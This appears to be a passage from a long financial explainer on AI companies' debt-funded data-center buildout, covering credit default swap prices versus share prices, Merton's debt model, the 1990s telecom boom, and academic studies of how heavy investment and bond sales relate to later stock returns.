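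The price-earnings ratio can also fall without a fall in the share price. Suppose a share costs $300 and analysts expect a profit of $10 a share, so the ratio is 30. If they raise their forecast to $12 and the share price stays the same, the ratio drops to 25, but shareholders have lost nothing. In a year when profit forecasts rose quickly, some of the falls in Kabra's ratio could have happened this way.

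Above all, Kabra measured changes that happened at the same time, whereas a warning has to come first. On 4 December, Oracle's CDS price rose by 0.21 percentage points and its shares fell by 7.8%, after reports that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20%. Oracle depends heavily on OpenAI's payments, so the news was bad for both lenders and shareholders. But a shareholder who saw the new CDS price that evening had already lost the 7.8%. The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt likewise passed 10% a year on 14 October, the day its shares fell by 15%.

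To test the advice properly, Kabra would have to compare each week's change in CDS prices with the change in share prices over the following weeks. Alphabet's history does not clearly support the advice. Its CDS price rose 70% in the year to August 2026, yet in June its shares sold for about twice the average price it had paid for buybacks in the first half of 2025. Its CDS price reached a record in mid-October, before its shares fell on its results later that month. But a price that rises for most of a year reaches many records, and some of them will come before a fall in the shares by chance.

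Kabra has better reason to distrust earnings per share. Most of the rise in Alphabet's second-quarter profit came from gains on its stakes in other companies, which have little bearing on whether it can pay for its data centers. Kabra told Dow Jones that the market had become "myopically focused" on the hyperscalers' free cash flow and funding needs. A shareholder with the same concern can also look up free cash flow, without working out how much of a CDS price is due to hedging.

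### Why shares and default insurance are linked

The economist Robert Merton explained the connection in *On the Pricing of Corporate Debt* (1974). If a company's only debt is $50 billion, due in five years, its shareholders are in the same position as someone with an option to buy its assets for $50 billion on that date, because the lenders are repaid first. The shareholders use the option only if the assets are worth more than $50 billion, and otherwise leave them to the lenders.

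The lenders get $50 billion or the value of the assets, whichever is less, and a CDS insures them against the shortfall. The share price and the price of the CDS therefore both depend on what the assets are worth, how much that value swings, and how much the company owes.

The table applies Merton's formula to two companies, assuming that the value of their assets has a standard deviation of 30% a year (40% in the last row) and that Treasuries yield 5%. The spread stands in for the CDS price.

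| Company | Debt due in five years | Value of assets | Value of shares | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little debt | $10 billion | $100 billion | $92.2 billion | Almost zero |
| Little debt, after a fall | $10 billion | $80 billion | $72.2 billion | Almost zero |
| Heavy debt | $50 billion | $100 billion | $62.5 billion | 0.8 points |
| Heavy debt, after a fall | $50 billion | $80 billion | $43.7 billion | 1.4 points |
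| Heavy debt, riskier assets | $50 billion | $100 billion | $65.0 billion | 2.1 points |

When the assets lose a fifth of their value, the heavily indebted company's shares fall by 30% and its spread nearly doubles. The shares of the company with little debt fall by 22%, but its lenders are still so well protected that its spread barely changes. Alphabet is much more like the company with little debt. At the end of June its long-term debt was only about 2% of the market value of its shares, so the shares could lose a fifth of their value without giving lenders much reason to worry. In Merton's model, insurance against Alphabet's default should cost almost nothing, so the actual price of 0.56% must mostly reflect risks the model leaves out, the premium that sellers charge, and demand for hedging. Oracle, with nearly $130 billion of debt, is closer to the heavily indebted company.

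The last row shows that default insurance can become more expensive while shares rise. If a company's assets become riskier, they could end up worth far more or far less. Shareholders would collect the extra gains, so lenders would face only the risk of larger losses. A company that borrows to make a big bet on AI may be making its assets riskier, which might explain how CDS prices and share prices could both climb for much of a year.

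### Which market moves first

In Merton's model, neither market moves first, because investors in both know what the company's assets are worth. In practice, some investors learn news sooner or trade on it faster. Most published evidence suggests that share prices tend to move before CDS prices. 24/7 Wall St. took the opposite view, calling rising CDS prices one of the more reliable early warnings for shareholders because credit traders tend to react first.

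Norden and Weber (2009) found in *The Co-movement of Credit Default Swap, Bond and Stock Markets* that share prices generally moved before the price of default insurance (CDS) and bond spreads in an international group of companies from 2000 to 2002. Hilscher, Pollet and Wilson (2015) found in *Are Credit Default Swaps a Sideshow?* that share returns helped predict CDS returns over the following days and weeks, but CDS returns did not help predict share returns. They think informed investors mainly trade shares because it costs less, and that many CDS traders are slow to notice news.

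Acharya and Johnson (2007), in *Insider Trading in Credit Derivatives*, found an important exception ahead of bad news about a company's credit, when CDS prices moved before share prices. The effect was stronger for companies that dealt with more banks. A bank may learn in private that a borrower is in trouble, and the results suggest that some banks traded on what they knew.

That exception fits Oracle better than Alphabet, since Oracle has borrowed heavily from banks and has a weaker rating. A sudden jump in the price of Oracle's default insurance on a day without news might therefore be worth a shareholder's attention. But these studies were all done before the hyperscalers' CDS traded actively, and the buyers have changed. Kabra now recommends CDS partly because it is difficult and very expensive to insure against a fall in the hyperscalers' shares with put options, which let an investor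 sell a share at a fixed price. As more shareholders take that advice, CDS prices will reflect more of shareholders' own fears and less independent information from lenders.

### When shares and bonds fall together

Many people own AI companies' shares through a stock fund and the same companies' debt through a bond fund or a pension. Farran warned that such portfolios could "end up taking a hit from both directions" if enthusiasm for AI fades. The losses on the shares and the debt would differ greatly in size.

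In Stefan Hepp's illustrative stress test for Chicago Booth, shareholders lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion and lenders lose $60 billion to $140 billion, so shareholders' losses are at least 70 times as large. In Merton's model, shareholders also lose more than lenders, because a company can lose much of its market value and still repay its debts.

The lenders' figure includes only permanent losses. Bond funds have to report market prices, which could temporarily fall by more. If hyperscalers' spreads widened by one percentage point, their bonds would lose roughly $40 billion in value, even if every company later repaid in full.

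Most of the permanent losses in Hepp's test fall on private credit funds and funds that lend to AI infrastructure. Much of their money comes from pension plans, endowments and private-equity-owned insurers. Because private loans seldom trade, the losses would appear gradually, as funds lowered their valuations or failed to refinance a project. A worker could see a stock fund drop within days but learn only much later that their pension plan had also lost money on data-center loans.

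For an ordinary saver, a rough calculation gives the scale. Take someone with $60,000 in an S&P 500 fund and $40,000 in a fund of investment-grade corporate bonds:

- **Shares:** Hyperscalers make up about 20% of the stock fund. If their shares fall by 40%, the saver loses $4,800.
- **AI bonds:** AI companies make up about 14% of the bond fund, going by JPMorgan's 2025 estimate. If wider spreads cut the price of those bonds by 7%, the saver loses about $400.

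So the AI bonds add about a twelfth to the loss on the shares. Treasury yields matter far more because they affect every bond in the fund. If a slump in AI led investors to expect lower interest rates and Treasury yields fell by one percentage point, a typical corporate bond fund would gain about 7%, or $2,800 for this saver, which would offset more than half of the loss on the shares. If yields rose by a point instead, the saver would lose another $2,800. In 2022, when inflation drove up interest rates, the S&P 500 lost about 18% including dividends and American investment-grade corporate bonds lost about 16%, even though there was no crisis in AI debt.

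## What earlier borrowing booms did to stockholders

In the late 1990s, American telecommunications companies borrowed heavily to build internet networks, and their shareholders lost most of their money when demand fell short. This is one of the closest precedents for the AI buildout, but it is only one case. Researchers have also followed thousands of companies that invested or borrowed heavily, and found much milder effects on shareholders of large companies with good credit ratings.

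### The telecom boom

After Congress opened the telephone business to more competition in 1996, American companies raised hundreds of billions of dollars in bonds and loans, much of it to lay fiber-optic cable. Many of them expected internet traffic to double every 100 days, a figure the carrier WorldCom helped spread. Traffic actually doubled about once a year, so over three years it grew about eightfold instead of 2,000-fold. Engineers also learned to send many colors of light down one strand of glass, so each cable could carry far more than its builders had planned. By common estimates, less than 5% of the long-distance fiber was in use when the boom ended.

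Laying a cable is expensive, but sending more traffic through it costs almost nothing. A carrier with idle fiber and interest to pay will therefore sell capacity at almost any price. Bandwidth costs fell by 90% after the crash, according to Morningstar's *Why the AI Spending Spree Could Spell Trouble for Investors*, which summarizes research from fund manager Wu's *Surviving the AI Capex Boom* (2025).

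In May 2001, WorldCom sold $11.9 billion of investment-grade bonds, a record for an American company at the time. Fourteen months later it filed for bankruptcy with about $41 billion of debt, after admitting to hiding billions of dollars of costs. Most of its bondholders recovered about 36 cents on the dollar. At that rate, all its lenders together would have lost about $26 billion. Shareholders got nothing for stock that had been worth roughly $180 billion at its peak in 1999.

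The fraud makes WorldCom an extreme case, but Wu's figures show that telecom shares as a group fell by 92% and were still 60% below their peak 25 years later, in 2025.

The bankruptcies also hurt carriers that survived. WorldCom left bankruptcy in 2004 with less than $6 billion of debt, so it could undercut rivals that were still paying interest on all their debt.

Most of the people who profited from the fiber had not paid to lay it. Global Crossing, which owned an international network, filed for bankruptcy with $12.4 billion of debt, and a Singaporean company then bought a majority stake for $250 million. Wu credits the cheap bandwidth with helping Netflix and Facebook grow.

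Cheap AI chips might not help later companies the way cheap fiber did. Fiber from 1999 still works, and new equipment at each end can increase its capacity. George Calhoun, a professor at Stevens Institute of Technology, warned in Paoli's *Borrowing by AI companies represents a 'mounting potential threat'* (2025) that newer technology could leave AI hardware uncompetitive before its owners had paid it off.

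### Borrowing then and now

Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, said in December 2025 that technology companies were issuing more bonds than in the late 1990s, even after adjusting for inflation. He added that internet companies in those years had little debt because they raised money from shares and venture capital. He thinks the borrowing will not itself bring down the AI companies, but it could quickly become a problem if they disappoint investors and their shares fall.

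Two things weaken this comparison. The American economy has grown by about 70% since 2000 after inflation, so the same amount of borrowing is a smaller burden. Zandi also describes internet companies but leaves out telecom carriers, the heavy borrowers of the 1990s. If the comparison of bond sales also excludes them, it exaggerates how unusual the present borrowing is.

The internet companies also show how much shareholders can lose when companies have little debt. Wu followed a group of popular internet companies from 2000 to 2019. Their sales grew by 12% a year, as investors had hoped, yet their shares lost 80% of their value by 2002 and took 18 years to recover. Investors had paid $33 for each dollar of yearly sales, and that price later fell to $5. A company whose sales grow by 12% a year needs nearly 17 years to offset such a drop. The telecom carriers' shares were also expensive in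 2000, so debt cannot explain all of their 92% fall.

### A boom that ended better

Bank of America Institute cites the personal computer boom as one that became more sustainable because productivity and economic growth helped absorb the investment. It probably also helped that computer makers and software companies funded themselves mostly with shares and profits. Microsoft, for example, had almost no debt when it went public in 1986. Customers bought machines a few at a time, so companies didn't have to build ten years' worth of capacity in advance.

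Many shareholders still lost money. In mid-1983, investors valued a dozen young disk-drive makers at more than $5 billion in total. By the end of 1984, that value had fallen to about $1.4 billion because too many companies had entered the business. Since so little debt was involved, the losses mostly didn't spread beyond the shareholders.

Productivity gains were also slow to arrive. Output per hour in American businesses grew by about 1.5% a year until 1995 and by nearly 3% a year over the following decade. A company like Microsoft could wait for the gains because it had profits and no lenders to repay, but the telecom carriers had to pay interest whether or not the traffic came.

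Today's hyperscalers have large profits from other businesses, as Microsoft did, but they build years ahead of demand, as the carriers did.

### Companies that invest heavily

Titman, Wei and Xie (2004) studied American companies' share returns from 1973 to 1996. They compared each company's latest capital expenditure, as a share of sales, with its own average over the previous three years:

abnormal investment = latest capex-to-sales ratio / three-year average ratio − 1

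A company whose investment rises from its usual 15% of sales to 30% has abnormal investment of 100%. The fifth of companies with the largest increases later returned roughly two percentage points a year less than the fifth with the smallest, after allowing for size and similar characteristics. Advisor Perspectives' *Soaring Capital Expenditures in the Tech Sector* applies the finding to today's companies and recounts the researchers' suspicion that investors are slow to notice when managers build empires.

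The effect was stronger among companies with plenty of cash and little debt, and it appeared only in periods when hostile takeovers were rare. That is worrying for the hyperscalers' stockholders, because these companies began the boom rich in cash and are too big for anyone to take over. The finding also suggests that debt can protect shareholders, because interest payments leave managers with less money to waste. But the hyperscalers are borrowing to build more, so their debt is not yet restraining their spending.

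In *Asset growth and the cross-section of stock returns*, Cooper, Gulen and Schill (2008) used a simpler measure, the percentage change in a company's total assets over a year. They sorted nonfinancial American companies into ten groups by asset growth each year from 1968 to 2003 and tracked their shares for the next year. The slowest-growing group beat its benchmark by 9.1%, and the fastest-growing group fell short by 10.4%, a gap of 19.5 percentage points.

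That result gives small companies the same weight as large ones. When the researchers weighted companies by market value, the gap shrank to 8.4 points. They reported that asset growth still predicted returns among large companies. But in *Dissecting Anomalies*, Fama and French (2008) split American shares from 1963 to 2005 into three size groups and found no reliable effect among the largest companies, which made up more than 90% of the market's value.

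Part of the disagreement may come from how they measured growth. Fama and French used assets per share. If a company doubles its assets by doubling its number of shares, its growth is zero by their measure and 100% by Cooper and colleagues'. Both measures include growth funded by debt. So in Fama and French's data, large companies that expanded by borrowing or reinvesting profits did not generally do worse afterwards.

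Fu's *Dissecting the Asset Growth Anomaly* (2014) offers an explanation that fits this pattern. The usual database left out most returns for the month when a company was delisted, and those returns averaged −38.3%. Many shrinking companies were close to failure, so the omission overstated their returns. The typical company in the fastest-growing group had increased its assets by 125% in a year, and 87% of the group had recently sold a large amount of shares or debt. After subtracting the growth paid for with outside money, Fu found no robust link between the remaining growth and later returns.

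In *Understanding the asset growth anomaly*, O'Donovan finds that the effect has disappeared and attributes this partly to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that tightened American accounting rules after scandals at WorldCom and other companies.

Wu's more recent research seems to contradict this. He found that fast-growing companies lagged cautious ones by 8.4% a year between 1963 and 2025, in all ten sectors of the market. But the 62-year average could be that high even if the effect has been zero since 2003. The gap would then have had to average about 13% a year before 2003, which is lower than the gap Cooper and colleagues found when they weighted companies equally. Wu also has a commercial interest, since his firm sells two funds based on his research.

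Alpha Architect's *What Is behind the Asset Growth and Investment Growth Anomalies?* (2015) describes a study that found low returns across the whole stock market after years in which companies in general had expanded their assets quickly. This result matters more to someone who owns an index fund than comparisons between companies do, but there have been few such booms to learn from.

### Companies that sell debt

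If outside money explains most of the poor returns, the type of money matters. Spiess and Affleck-Graves (1999), in *The long-run performance of stock returns following debt offerings*, studied 392 sales of ordinary bonds by American companies between 1975 and 1989. They compared each borrower's share returns over the five years after the sale with those of a company of similar size and valuation that had sold neither shares nor bonds to the public in the previous five years.

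The median borrower's shares returned 43.8%, and the median partner's returned 65.8%. The table gives the median gap within pairs, which is negative when borrowers did worse.

| Borrowers | Median gap over five years, in percentage points | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| All | −18.7 | Yes |
| High-yield debt | −36.4 | Yes |
| Investment-grade debt | −2.5 | No |
| Smallest fifth of companies | −69.0 | Yes |
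| Largest fifth of companies | +10.0 | No |
| Debt sale below about 10% of market value | +11.6 | No |
| Years with few debt sales | −7.9 | No |
| Years with many debt sales | −25.6 | Yes |

Most hyperscalers belong in the groups that did not fall behind. The typical bond sale in the study equaled 29% of the company's market value. Alphabet's $25 billion sale in August equaled about 0.6% of its market value at its June share price.

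The last row is less reassuring, because 2026 has been a record year for bond sales. Spiess and Affleck-Graves think companies sell securities of every kind when their shares are overpriced, and that many companies are overpriced at the same time. They did not report how the shares of large, investment-grade borrowers performed in the busy years alone.

The true gap could also be larger than the small one measured, because five-year share returns vary widely. In the middle half of all the pairs, the gap ranged from −118 to +68 points. If the 207 investment-grade pairs varied as much, their true median gap could plausibly be anywhere from about −26 to +21 points.

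Other studies of ordinary bonds also found little harm. Dichev and Piotroski (1999), in *The Performance of Long-run Stock Returns*, found no abnormal stock returns after companies issued ordinary debt. But the stocks of companies that issued convertible debt, which holders can exchange for shares, trailed the market by 50% to 70% over five years.

Billett, Flannery and Garfinkel (2011), in *Frequent issuers' influence on long-run post-issuance returns*, suspected that a few companies repeatedly raising money in different ways had distorted the earlier results. They examined about a million monthly returns from 1983 to 2005 and recorded which kinds of financing each company had used in the previous three years, including share sales, public debt and bank loans. After public debt alone, shares did better than expected by 0.19 percentage points a month, though this could have been chance. Companies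 that had used three kinds of financing within three years lagged by about 4.9% a year, and those that had used four lagged by 16.9%.

Among the AI borrowers, Oracle has combined bonds with large bank loans, and SpaceX sold its first public shares and its first bonds in the same month. Alphabet has sold bonds, ordinary shares and convertible preferred stock. But Billett and colleagues counted a financing only if it was a company's first public share sale or was worth at least 5% of the company's market value. For Alphabet, that threshold would be about $215 billion, so none of its sales in 2026 would have counted.

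In *The relation between corporate financing activities, analysts' forecasts and stock returns*, Bradshaw, Richardson and Sloan (2006) added the net cash a company raised from lenders to the net cash it raised from shareholders, after buybacks and dividends, and divided the total by the company's assets. Their sample covered 99,329 company-years from 1971 to 2000.

The tenth of companies that raised the most debt lagged others of similar size by 8.1% over the next year. When all financing is counted, the tenth that raised the least beat the tenth that raised the most by 15.5 percentage points. On average, companies that raised money equal to 10% of their assets had returns two percentage points lower the next year. Analysts had also been too optimistic about the profits of companies that raised the most, which supports the idea that their shares had been overpriced.

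Alphabet has changed greatly on this measure. It was buying back shares in early 2025, but raised more than $100 billion from lenders and shareholders in the first half of 2026. However, Bradshaw and colleagues counted every company equally, so their averages mostly reflect small companies.

Researchers still dispute the reason for the pattern. *Weighing the Evidence on the Relation between External Corporate Financing Activities* reanalyzed the link and found it was no longer significant after allowing for accruals, broadly the gap between a company's reported profits and its cash flow. Companies usually raise money to spend it, so the effect of the financing is hard to separate from the effect of what it paid for.

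The record is clearer for companies that sell new shares than for those that sell bonds. Fama and French found that the companies that issued the most shares did badly in every size group, though smaller issues usually had no such effect. The average large company in their data increased its share count by 2.9% a year, while Alphabet's sale would add at most about 2.1%.

There is no reliable evidence that selling bonds leads to poor share returns for large companies with investment-grade ratings. This may not apply to the hyperscalers, mainly because past samples contain nothing quite like them. A typical large borrower in the 1980s was not raising money for the same project as its four biggest rivals.

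### How AI spending compares with past booms

Bank of America Institute compared the buildout with earlier ones in its August paper. Public and private investment in buildings, equipment and other business assets was 17.7% of American GDP, slightly above its long-term average but below past peaks. Private investment alone was 14.1% of GDP, closer to the top of its range. The economy was already investing heavily before AI spending took off, so it has less room to absorb mistakes than in booms that started from a lower base.

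The bank's researchers estimated that the country could add about $400 billion of investment a year before matching earlier peaks, or $700 billion under more generous assumptions. In an economy of roughly $32 trillion, an extra $400 billion would bring total investment to about 19% of GDP.

They found less room for the hyperscalers themselves. Measured against GDP, the companies' spending was already near the highest levels that railroads, oil and telecoms had reached in their own booms. The researchers estimated how much more the companies could spend each year in three ways:

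- about $85 billion, judging by the size of the economy
- about $230 billion, judging by the companies' sales
- about $250 billion to $370 billion, judging by their earnings

Alphabet alone expects to increase its capex by about $100 billion in 2027, which would use up the lowest estimate. Exceeding that estimate would put more pressure on power, labor and equipment, though it would not make a crash inevitable. Higher building costs reduce what shareholders earn. The higher estimates depend on sales and earnings that the boom has lifted, so the companies' apparent room to spend would shrink if AI customers cut back.

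In October 2025, Wu calculated that AI spending already exceeded the internet boom's peak relative to GDP, and even the railroad boom of the 1860s and 1870s after allowing for how quickly chips wear out. That allowance matters because $1 billion of track that lasts 30 years loses about $33 million of value a year, while $1 billion of chips that last five years loses $200 million.

The hyperscalers are financially stronger than many companies in earlier booms, as Bank of America Institute points out, but they are using up their cash quickly. Early in 2026, Goldman Sachs analysts calculated that capex would take about 92% of the hyperscalers' operating cash flow that year, a higher share than in the dot-com boom, according to Finviz's *AI Overdrive*. By the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta were each spending more on capex than their operating cash flow.

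Today's AI borrowers could stop building more easily than the telecom carriers could. Interest still takes only a small share of Alphabet's operating profit, so if the company cut its building program, it could comfortably pay its lenders from its other businesses. Its purchase commitments would be harder to get out of than its interest payments.

Demand is the biggest difference from the telecom boom. The carriers left most of their fiber unused, whereas cloud customers are quickly taking up new computing capacity. That demand could weaken suddenly if AI developers could no longer raise money.

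The asset manager Robeco, in *The renaissance of the tangible economy* (2026), warned that companies that expand their assets quickly have tended to underperform, but thought the spending might also protect the largest companies by making it harder for others to compete with them. In the telecom boom, by contrast, many carriers laid cable along the same routes. Wu is more worried about rivalry among the largest companies. Each would do better if they all spent moderately, but none wants to fall behind, so they may build until prices fall and customers get most of the benefit.

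Someone who owns the whole stock market also owns shares in many of those customers, so cheap computing could eventually make up for some of the losses on the hyperscalers. Such gains took a long time to arrive after the telecom boom. The S&P 500 fell by almost half between 2000 and 2002, and by then Netflix had only just gone public and Facebook did not yet exist.
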